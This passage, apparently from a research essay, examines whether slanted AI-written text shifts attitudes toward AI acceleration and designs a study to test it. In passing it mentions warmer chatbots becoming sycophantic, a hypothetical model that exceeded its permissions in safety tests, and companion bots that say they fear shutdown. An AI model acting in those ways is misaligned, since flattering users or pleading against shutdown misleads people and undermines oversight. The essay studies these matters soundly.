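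Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14 per cent mentioned the assistant's possible effect on opinions. In the control group, 35 per cent said social media is good for society. If 14 per cent of the people with the favourable assistant had guessed the purpose, at most 65 per cent of those guessers could have switched to that answer to please the researchers. If they all had, the total would have risen by about 9 percentage points (14 × 0.65). The actual rise was 10 points, which suggests that a wish to please the researchers doesn't fully explain it.

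The calculation assumes that everyone who guessed said so, but some people may have followed a hint they couldn't put into words. The researchers also argue that people who didn't notice the slant can't have been trying to comply with it, but that argument relies on the same doubtfully worded questions about balance and influence. Dropping the 14 per cent from the analysis wouldn't cleanly solve the problem either, because that would again be post hoc selection.

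Researchers can test directly whether readers are giving the answers they think the researchers want. They tell one random group that they expect the article to make people keener on AI, tell another that they expect the opposite, and tell a third nothing. Suppose the article appeared to shift attitudes by 5 points. If the two hinted groups end up only 1 point apart, readers' private guesses about what the researchers expect probably can't explain that shift, since a guess is usually a weaker cue than an explicit statement. A 6-point gap would put the whole shift in doubt. Some people will deliberately defy the hint, so the researchers should look at the spread of answers as well as the average.

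Researchers can also measure attitudes in a separate survey a week later. If the survey appears to come from different researchers and AI is only one of ten topics, participants have much less reason to connect it to the text. However, a real shift could fade during that week, so a null result could mean that the original change was only politeness or that it was genuine but short-lived.

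## Do small effects add up in everyday use?

An AI-written summary that shifts a reader's attitude toward AI acceleration by a fraction of a point hardly matters by itself, but people read a lot of AI text. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 60 per cent of US adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. About a quarter used a chatbot daily, although only 13 per cent used one to get news. Most of the AI text people read probably has nothing to do with AI policy, but someone who reads one relevant text a week reads 52 a year. The total effect of those texts depends on how much of each shift remains when the person reads the next one.

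### Accumulate, level off or fade

Suppose each relevant text shifts a reader's attitude by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who reads one such text a week would move 15.6 points in a year if the shifts never faded. If each shift faded completely within days, the reader would never be more than 0.3 points from where they started.

Between these extremes, the total levels off. The further the reader has moved, the more fades each week, until the weekly loss equals the weekly gain. If half of any shift fades in two weeks, the share left after one week is *r* = 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.707. Just after the *n*th weekly text, the total is

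0.3 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*).

That gives 0.77 points after four weeks and 0.96 after eight. The limit is 0.3 ÷ (1 − *r*), or about 1 point, however many years the reader goes on. The limit changes a great deal with how often people read such texts and how fast the shifts fade:

| | Half fades in 1 week | Half fades in 2 weeks | Half fades in 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text a week | 0.6 points | 1.0 | 1.9 |
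| One text a day | 3.2 points | 6.2 | 12.3 |

The bottom row probably overstates the effect. The model assigns the tenth summary that calls safety testing a delay the same 0.3 points as the first, but people who read about AI policy every day tend to have firm opinions already, and the tenth summary tells them little new.

The model may also underestimate the total shift, because it assumes that every effect eventually fades. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, about 15 per cent of AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months (1.9 of 12.9 points). With a two-week half-life, less than a tenth of 1 per cent would have remained. If 15 per cent of each 0.3-point shift were permanent, the permanent part would add about 2.3 points a year and would never level off. The confidence interval for the 1.9 points is wide, so the yearly increase could be anywhere from half a point to 4 points.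 The lasting effect was also measured after a long argument with a chatbot, and skimming a summary may have no lasting effect.

### Four weeks of conversations

The best evidence on repeated use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 to make five versions, ranging from one that wrote coldly and formally to one that wrote warmly and encouraged a relationship. Then they ran two preregistered experiments with British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the same version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later, with no conversations in between. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK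 policy, and varied at random whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their sense that the AI was more like a friend than a tool was about 14 points higher with the warm versions, and this gap seems to have formed within a week and then stayed about the same.

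The study comes closest to showing that effects add up in its results on people's beliefs about AI in general. After four weeks, people who had talked to warm versions scored 4.9 points higher than those who had talked to cold ones on questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. After a single session the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to AI systems as a whole.

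The timing of the questions could also explain the difference. People in the four-week experiment answered right after their last conversation, while people in the other experiment answered a month after their only one. A single conversation might have changed beliefs just as much, but the change could have faded before anyone measured it. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that people weren't randomly assigned to one session or many.

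The treatment was warmth, not a slant in favour of AI, and the warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. A stronger belief in AI consciousness could shift someone's views on the pace of AI development in either direction. They might want to slow down to avoid creating beings that suffer, or they might oppose restrictions out of sympathy, as in Barnes's scenario of companion bots that say they fear being shut down. The study's results still matter for ordinary chatbots, because the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already slightly warm.

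Half of the participants discussed policy with a model that argued for a proposal, and they rated their support before and after each conversation. Those ratings could eventually provide better evidence, because they might show whether people become easier or harder to shift by the twentieth day, but Kirk and colleagues left their analysis of influence to a separate paper.

Testing whether small effects add up requires people to return to the same topic, as they did in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 770 Italian adults each talked to one model once a week for four weeks about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation they rated how far it had changed their views. But self-reports are a poor measure of change, and adding up the four ratings wouldn't give a total, since someone could move one way in the first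 week and back in the second. There is also no control group, because everyone talked to a model. Only 29 per cent of the 2,644 people who registered ended up in the data, and those who came back four times may well have liked talking to chatbots more than those who dropped out.

### Why heavier users like AI more

If the effects of slanted text add up, people who use chatbots often should be more favourable to AI, and in Britain they are. *Large Language Models in the UK* surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. People who used chatbots at least weekly scored 18.9 points higher than everyone else on a 100-point scale from harms to benefits, after adjustment for age, gender, education and politics. Their odds of being worried about the risks were about a third of other people's.

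Slanted text is unlikely to explain all of a 19-point gap. GPT-4o's default accounts of history shifted readers by only about 2.5 points, and the weekly reader in the model above never shifts by much more than 1 point.

Enthusiasts are also more likely to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots why not, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Much of the gap in attitudes could therefore exist before anyone reads AI text.

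Experience with chatbots could widen the gap between users and non-users further. Three in ten US adults said chatbots help their productivity, and 5 per cent said chatbots hurt it. Someone who saves an hour a week has good reason to think better of the technology. Following people from before their first conversation would show how much of the gap existed at the start, but it wouldn't separate the effect of useful experience from that of slanted text, because both begin with that conversation. Separating them would take an experiment that varies the text while people keep using the tool.

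Among Americans, the age group that uses chatbots more is also more pessimistic about AI, which is the opposite of the pattern among British users. About 66 per cent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48 per cent of the younger group expect AI to have a negative effect on society, against 35 per cent of the older one. Asian Americans fit the British pattern, since they use chatbots the most and are the most optimistic. Comparisons between groups can therefore be selected to support either the claim that AI use makes people keener on AI or the claim that it makes them less keen.

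Between 61 and 65 per cent of adults in every age group say AI is advancing too quickly, even though the youngest adults are almost three times as likely as the oldest to use chatbots. Age groups differ in many other ways, so these figures can't rule out an effect of use, but they don't support the idea that heavy use alone makes people want acceleration.

### A worried public that uses AI more and more

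Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
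| All adults | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in worry came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The total has hardly changed since then, but only because younger people became more worried while people in their fifties and early sixties became less so. Meanwhile, chatbot use rose from a third of U.S. adults in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, though the wording of the question changed.

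This is decent evidence against a large effect. If AI text had made users 20 points more enthusiastic, something equally strong would have had to offset it. But it is almost no help in detecting a small effect. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the line between "more concerned" and the other answers runs near the middle. A one-point shift towards enthusiasm would then move about 1.6 per cent of people out of the "more concerned" group. If it affected only the half of adults who use chatbots, the national figure would fall by 0.8 percentage points, say from 52.8 to 52, which is less than the latest survey's margin of error of 1.8 points.

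Other changes could easily hide a difference that small. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 to 71 per cent. Fears about AI also have older causes. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that many people mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* when they explain their fears. She said they also feel that they can't opt out of AI or tell when they are dealing with it.

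People can also worry about AI without wanting less of it. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Almost half (48.6 per cent) thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, yet 61.2 per cent supported research involving AI, and about 52 per cent supported industry funding for it. The published results don't compare people who use AI with people who don't.

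Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that almost two-thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, about a fifth thought the pace was about right, and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. One survey can't show whether these views are changing. But because so few people want AI to advance faster, a pro-AI slant would for now have to work mainly by persuading people who want it slower that the present pace is fine.

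### Many models with one slant

The best reason to take small effects seriously is that they might all point the same way. We can treat the slant of each text as the sum of two parts, one shared by all models and one specific to that text. The specific parts tend to cancel as people read more. If they typically measure 3 points, their average across *n* texts is about 3 ÷ √*n*, which is 1 point after nine texts and 0.3 after a hundred. A shared part of 1 point is still 1 point after a hundred texts. Using several chatbots therefore protects people from the quirks of any one of them, but not from a slant they all share.

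Models seem to share some slants. For example, Trabelsi and colleagues found that they overestimate AI salaries. It is unknown whether they also share a slant on how fast AI should advance, and in which direction. If they shared a tendency to mention the risk of extinction, that would push readers toward favoring a slowdown.

The opposing argument is that everything else people see and hear about AI far outweighs whatever chatbots add. Simon makes a version of this argument when he doubts that laboratory effects persist in everyday life. Politics alone can move opinion far enough to make a 1-point shift look trivial. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 percentage points, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 per cent, probably because the president changed.

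But a larger effect can hide a smaller one without removing it. If the news lowers support for fast AI development by 10 points and chatbots raise it by 1, support ends up 9 points lower instead of 10. Opposing messages might also weaken the chatbots' effect. A short warning that AI can be one-sided roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, and critical news stories could act as a similar warning that people remember when they use a chatbot. Counterarguments could also make shifts fade sooner. If the half-life in the weekly model drops from two weeks to one, the limit on the accumulated shift drops from 1 point to 0.6.

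The news may not turn people against AI. Eom and colleagues found more support for industry funding of AI research among people who pay attention to the media, especially to stories about the political or ethical side of new technology (60 per cent, against 52 per cent overall). They write that attention "increased" support, but a survey can't show that, because people who follow such stories may already have been more interested in technology.

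News can also compete with chatbots only if people get it somewhere else. In the British survey, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television on all six topics, which included elections, health and climate change. They trusted experts and online search more than chatbots, but search results now often begin with an AI summary. Someone who asks a chatbot about news coverage of AI gets the opposing messages too, but the model selects and words them.

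For now, the swamping argument seems more convincing for attitudes toward the general pace of AI, since most people already have an opinion on that and hear about it from many sides. It is much weaker for an obscure bill on safety testing. A chatbot's summary may be the only account of the bill a reader sees, and the shift can matter without accumulating if it lasts until the reader signs a petition or writes to a representative.

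## What study would show an effect on attitudes toward AI acceleration?

A direct test would compare ordinary AI-written answers about AI with balanced versions of the same answers, and measure how fast readers then want AI to develop. The parts of such a study already exist separately. Shu and colleagues compared default AI text about history with Wikipedia's, Hou and colleagues gave people controlled versions of articles about AI, and pollsters regularly ask Americans about the pace of AI development.

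### Collecting and rebalancing the texts

Researchers would begin with a few hundred questions that people actually ask chatbots about AI, such as what a bill on safety testing would do or whether a new model is a big advance. They would put each question to several popular chatbots through ordinary accounts, because a chatbot can answer differently from the model it runs on. They would then select answers at random. Picking the most slanted answers would make an effect easier to find, but the result might not apply to what people usually read.

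Raters then score the slant of each answer without knowing which model wrote it. Half the raters should want faster AI development and half slower, because text that both groups approve of is the most promising baseline for writing about policy. If the scores show no consistent slant, the researchers can stop and save a lot of money. If default output leans toward slowing AI down, they should continue and expect readers' attitudes to shift in that direction.

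Next, an editor writes a rebalanced version of each answer. For the invented summary that presents a bill only as a delay, the editor would restore the mention of the three tests in which the model exceeded its permissions and explain that the three months are for outside testing. These edits make the rebalanced texts longer and partly human-written, and either difference might affect readers. The editor should therefore edit the originals about as much, without changing their slant, for instance by adding a sentence about where the company is based. New raters then check that the two versions differ in slant but not in clarity or quality.

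The researchers randomly assign participants to read one of four things:

- the original answers, with the harmless edits
- the rebalanced answers
- text about an unrelated subject
- an article that openly argues for faster AI development

The main test compares the original answers with the rebalanced ones. The group that reads about an unrelated subject shows whether reading about AI shifts attitudes regardless of tone. The open argument tests whether the study can detect an effect. In earlier experiments, articles that took a side on AI shifted attitudes by several points, so if the open argument has no effect, the study probably couldn't have detected a subtler slant.

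Each participant reads a few texts from a large pool, because an experiment with a single summary could only show the effect of that summary. These texts are mixed with others on different topics. Participants state their attitudes a few weeks before reading, right after, and one month and six months later. The awareness checks come after the attitude questions. To test for demand effects, some participants get a hint about the expected result.

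### Existing attitude scales leave out pace

One of the best-known psychological questionnaires on attitudes toward AI is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which Schepman and Rodway (2022) validated with a new set of participants in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*. People rate their agreement with 12 positive statements, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and 8 negative ones, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Each set gets its own score, and Schepman and Rodway advise against combining the two. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) tested a ten-item version, which also keeps the scores separate, on British samples totalling 1,406 people.

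In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view, that accepting AI and fearing it are two ends of one spectrum. Their 12-item scale, the ATTARI-12, gives a single score for people's thoughts and feelings about AI and their willingness to use it. Half of the items are worded positively and half negatively, but about 21 per cent of the variation the items shared still reflected whether an item was negatively worded, not what people thought of AI. Questions about pace would need the same mixture of wordings, or a general tendency to agree with statements could be mistaken for enthusiasm.

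The AIAS-4 is the shortest of the three, and Grassini designed it for quick use (*Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, 2023). According to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), its four items cover whether people think AI will improve their lives, will improve their work, and is good for humanity, and whether they expect to use it. Grassini's first version also included a statement that AI is a threat to humans, but he dropped it because the answers correlated only weakly with the rest. If seeing AI as a threat is only weakly related to finding it useful, wanting slower development may be too.

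None of the three scales has an item about pace. The ATTARI-12 comes closest with a statement about looking forward to future developments in AI, which *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reprints in German. But someone can look forward to those developments and still want them to come more slowly. The scales would be useful as secondary measures. If slanted text raised readers' AIAS-4 scores but did not change their views on pace, it would have made them like AI more without making them want it sooner. Risk and regulation also need separate questions, like the seven-point ones in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

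### What the polls get right and wrong

Pollsters ask about the pace of AI development, but their questions are better suited to measuring national opinion at one point in time than to an experiment. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63, 19 and 2 per cent for similar options, with another 16 per cent not sure. The higher figures for "about right" and "too slow" in the later poll could reflect events since February, or answers from people who would have chosen "not sure" if they had seen that option.

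Three options are also too coarse. A reader who moves from wanting a complete halt to wanting a mild slowdown has changed a great deal, but would answer "too fast" both times. The difference between stopping and slowing matters to the public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few people want to stop AI completely and that concerned people mostly want to slow it down.

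Other polls combine the pace of development with another issue. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Someone who wants rapid progress for the sake of medicine doesn't quite fit either answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, but a person could want slow development or heavy regulation without wanting both.

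A better model for the survey question is a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. This measures what people want, whereas an answer of "too fast" also depends on how fast they think AI is moving now, so a text that merely made progress seem slower could change it.

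### Draft questions about pace

A study could start with these four items, after an instruction to assume that every country would do the same:

1. "How fast should companies develop more powerful AI systems over the next two years?" (a slider from 0, stop completely, through 50, the same pace as now, to 100, as fast as possible)
2. "Suppose the next major advance in AI could come two years earlier or two years later. Which would you prefer?" (seven options, from "much prefer later" to "much prefer earlier")
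3. "I would be pleased if progress in AI slowed down." (seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with the score reversed)
4. "I want AI companies to develop more capable systems sooner than they now plan to." (the same seven options)

Researchers would convert all four answers to a 0–100 scale and average them. The instruction about other countries separates opinions on the pace of AI development from worries about falling behind a rival. A fifth question could ask about a slowdown in one country alone. Participants should also say how sure they are, which works better than a "not sure" option because that option would remove people from the average, perhaps more in one group than in another.

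These items would need a pilot to check, at a minimum, that known supporters of a pause and known supporters of acceleration get very different scores. It would also help to measure a choice that involves real money, such as how people divide a £1 bonus between an organisation that wants to slow AI and one that wants to speed it up.

### Separating slant from authorship

If readers of slanted AI text end up keener on acceleration than readers of a balanced newspaper article, the cause could be the slant, or it could be the way AI writes. A two-by-two design separates these by testing every combination. Journalists write a slanted and a balanced version from the same facts as the AI versions, in the same order, and blind raters confirm that the slants match. Nobody tells the readers who wrote what. Suppose the average attitudes afterwards are:

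| | Slanted text | Balanced text | Effect of slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 54 | 51 | 3 |
| Human-written | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Effect of AI authorship | 1 | 1 | |

The slant adds 3 points whoever wrote the text, and AI authorship adds 1 point whether or not the text is slanted. To find out whether AI authorship makes the slant more powerful, researchers subtract one effect of slant from the other:

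(54 − 51) − (53 − 50) = 0.

So it doesn't in this example. Comparing only the slanted AI text with the balanced human text would have shown a 4-point difference, with no way to tell how much of it came from the slant.

If the slanted AI text had averaged 57 instead, the slant would have added 6 points in AI text and 3 in human text, so AI authorship would have doubled the slant's effect. With the numbers in the table, though, an equally slanted journalist would shift readers as much as a chatbot. The reason to worry about chatbots in particular would then be that they give the same slant to so many people.

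### How many participants?

The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²,

where *δ* is the smallest difference the study should be able to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's answers. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80 per cent power).

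For a 1-point difference on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, this gives

2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 1 = 9,800 people in each group.

Measuring attitudes before the reading greatly reduces the number of people required. Most of the variation between people exists before they see any text, and researchers can subtract the part that earlier answers predict. If answers before and after correlate at *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.8, the factor is 0.36, so about 3,500 people per group are enough.

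A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for a good scale. Stein and colleagues found one of 0.804 when 150 German students completed the ATTARI-12 twice, about a month apart. A single slider would be less consistent. With a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 7,400 people per group. Averaging several questions helps, because their random errors partly cancel. If four questions measure the same attitude, their errors are independent, and each would correlate at 0.5 on its own, then the correlation for their average is

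4 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8.

The standard deviation of 25 may be slightly high. Among the 490 Americans who first completed the ATTARI-12, which measures general attitudes toward AI, the standard deviation was 0.83 on a 1–5 scale, or about 21 on a 0–100 scale. Using 21 would reduce the required sample to about 2,500 people per group, but views on the pace of AI development could easily vary more than general attitudes do.

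Halving the size of the effect to be detected quadruples the sample needed. In the last section's model of everyday reading, one text shifts a reader by an assumed 0.3 points. Detecting that directly would take about 39,000 people per group, even with the earlier measure. A more practical approach is to have people read a summary every weekday for four weeks. If half of any shift fades in two weeks, as in that model, twenty texts would add up to about 3.5 points by the last day. The real total would probably be smaller, because later summaries repeat points from earlier ones.

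The two-by-two design needs only about 1,800 people in each of its four groups to detect an average slant effect of 1 point, because readers of both AI and human text contribute to the estimate. Detecting whether AI authorship strengthens that effect by 1 point requires about 7,100 people per group, or more than 28,000 in total.

The six-month follow-up would be the part of the study least able to detect an effect. If 15 per cent of a 3-point shift remained, as in the contest between AI and human persuaders, the difference would be 0.45 points, and detecting it would require about 17,000 people per group. Some participants will drop out before then, so the researchers should recruit extra people or use an existing panel. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys about AI, conducted with an American online panel in February and March and in June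 and July, with about 1,300 respondents each.

### When is an effect too small to matter?

If the study found no significant difference, that wouldn't by itself show that slanted text is harmless, but an equivalence test could provide evidence that it is. The researchers choose a limit in advance, say 1 point, and test whether the effect lies between −1 and +1 by checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval falls within that range. They use a 90 per cent interval rather than a 95 per cent one because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each limit, each at the 5 per cent level.

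With 3,500 people per group and the earlier measure, the interval extends about 0.6 points on either side of the estimate. If the estimated effect is 0.2 points, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8, and the researchers can rule out an effect as large as 1 point. If the estimate is 0.6, the interval reaches 1.2. The effect then isn't significantly different from zero but could exceed 1 point, so the researchers should conclude that the study was too small. When the true effect is exactly zero, about 3,850 people per group give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an effect as large as 1 point.

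What counts as "no meaningful effect" depends largely on the limit chosen. With a limit of 5 points, the 2.5-point effect of GPT-4o's historical accounts would count as no meaningful effect. A limit of 0.1 points would be impossible to test.

One way to choose the limit for a single text is to work backwards from the size of shift that would matter in public life. A 1-point shift, which moves about 1.6 per cent of people across a line near the middle, could decide a close vote on an AI law, but not most votes. Shifts can also add up with repeated reading. If half of each shift fades in two weeks, someone who reads one such text a week ends up with about 3.4 times the effect of a single text. If a total shift of 3 points would be worrying, the limit for a single text should therefore be about 0.9 points.

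Researchers shouldn't choose the limit based on what they can afford to test, though they will be tempted to. Two people who disagree about the claim could agree on a limit and preregister it before anyone collects data, so that neither could later say that 0.8 points was obviously trivial or obviously alarming.

### Measuring the effect in everyday use

Even a month of assigned reading is artificial, because participants read what the researchers choose. An encouragement design is closer to real life. Researchers recruit people who rarely use chatbots and randomly offer half of them a free subscription and a small payment for using one to follow the news. After three months they compare the two halves' attitudes toward AI acceleration, including those of people who ignored the offer, because leaving those people out would undo the randomisation.

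Because some people ignore the offer and others start using chatbots without it, the difference between the halves understates the effect of use. Dividing by the difference in use corrects for this. If 60 per cent of the encouraged half and 20 per cent of the others use a chatbot regularly, and their average attitudes are 0.8 points apart, the estimate is

0.8 ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 2 points.

This estimate is the effect on people who used a chatbot because of the offer. It is correct only if the offer changes attitudes solely through chatbot use. A free subscription could make people grateful to AI companies, for example, so the half not offered one should get a gift of the same value. The design needs about six times as many participants as an experiment in which everyone complies, because the difference in attitudes between the halves is only 0.4 times the effect.

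The main weakness of studying people who start using a chatbot is that it can't isolate the effect of slant in the chatbot's text. These people may come to want faster AI development because the chatbot saves them time, whatever it writes about policy.

With a provider's help, researchers could vary only the slant of a model's answers about AI. The provider would randomly give some consenting users the usual model and others a version that writes balanced answers about AI policy but is otherwise as similar as possible, including in how it helps with emails and homework. Any consistent difference between the two groups' attitudes to acceleration would come from the answers about AI.

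Many users may never ask about AI acceleration. If one in twenty does during the study, a 3-point shift among them is only 0.15 points across all users. The researchers should therefore compare only people who ask a relevant question, counting from the first time they ask. The two versions give similar answers until then, so the version a user is assigned shouldn't affect whether they ask.

Researchers could also build their own chat app on a model's API and change the system prompt. They would keep control of the experiment, but participants might use an unfamiliar app differently from the chatbot they already have.

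### Consent, debriefing and independence

Telling participants the study's purpose would affect their answers, so they can't give fully informed consent. They can instead agree to a truthful but general description, which might state that they will read texts on several public issues, that some texts may be one-sided or written by AI, and that they will get the details at the end. An ethics committee should approve withholding the purpose. In the study with a provider, users should have to opt in, because accepting a chatbot's terms of service isn't sufficient consent.

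The follow-up complicates debriefing. Researchers can't measure how long the slant's effect lasts if they reveal it immediately, but if they wait six months, some participants may form opinions or vote based on a text the researchers knew was slanted. A delay seems acceptable for default output, since people could have got the same answers from a chatbot at home. It is much harder to justify for the openly one-sided article, whose readers should get the other side of the argument the same day. Researchers should debrief all participants before any vote on an AI law.

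Only telling participants that the text was biased may not help. In experiments led by Williams-Ceci, telling people about the bias just after they had used slanted autocomplete made no noticeable difference. A debriefing should therefore show the original text alongside the facts it left out, and researchers should measure attitudes again to see whether the debriefing worked.

AI companies have a stake in the result, and in the provider study one of them would also control the model and the records. The contract should bar changes to the model during the study, let the outside team hold the survey data and the list of who got which version, and give the company no veto over publication. The researchers should also question both versions every day through ordinary accounts to catch any change in slant. It isn't obvious which result a company would prefer, since leaders of companies that develop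 frontier AI have called for a slowdown, as the Los Angeles Times notes. Groups that campaign on the pace of AI have a stake too, so the study shouldn't depend on their money either.

### What each result would mean

No single result would settle the whole claim. The table assumes a limit of 1 point and a study large enough to test it.

| Result | Part of the claim | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
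| Blind raters find that default answers usually lean toward faster development | The text has a pro-AI slant | Support it, for the questions and models sampled |
| Raters find no lean, or a lean toward slowing down | The text has a pro-AI slant | Weaken it |
| Readers of the original answers want faster development than readers of the rebalanced ones | Reading shifts people, and the shift concerns pace | Support both |
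| The 90 per cent interval for that difference lies between −1 and +1 | Reading shifts people | Weaken it for the amount of reading tested, but not for years of it |
| The interval includes both zero and effects above 1 point | Reading shifts people | Neither. The study needs more participants |
| AIAS-4 scores rise, but an equivalence test shows no meaningful change in views on pace | The shift concerns pace | Weaken it. Readers like AI more but don't want it sooner |
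| Readers shift, but call the original answers slanted no more often than the rebalanced ones | Readers don't notice | Support it |
| Readers shift and most of them correctly identify the slant | Readers don't notice | Weaken it, though the influence would remain |
| The difference is still there after six months | The shift lasts | Support it |
| Slanted human text shifts readers as much as slanted AI text | None | Suggest that the slant matters, not AI's way of writing |
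| Users of the ordinary chatbot come to want faster development than users of the balanced version | People read enough for the slant to matter | Support it, and give the best evidence of a shift in everyday life |
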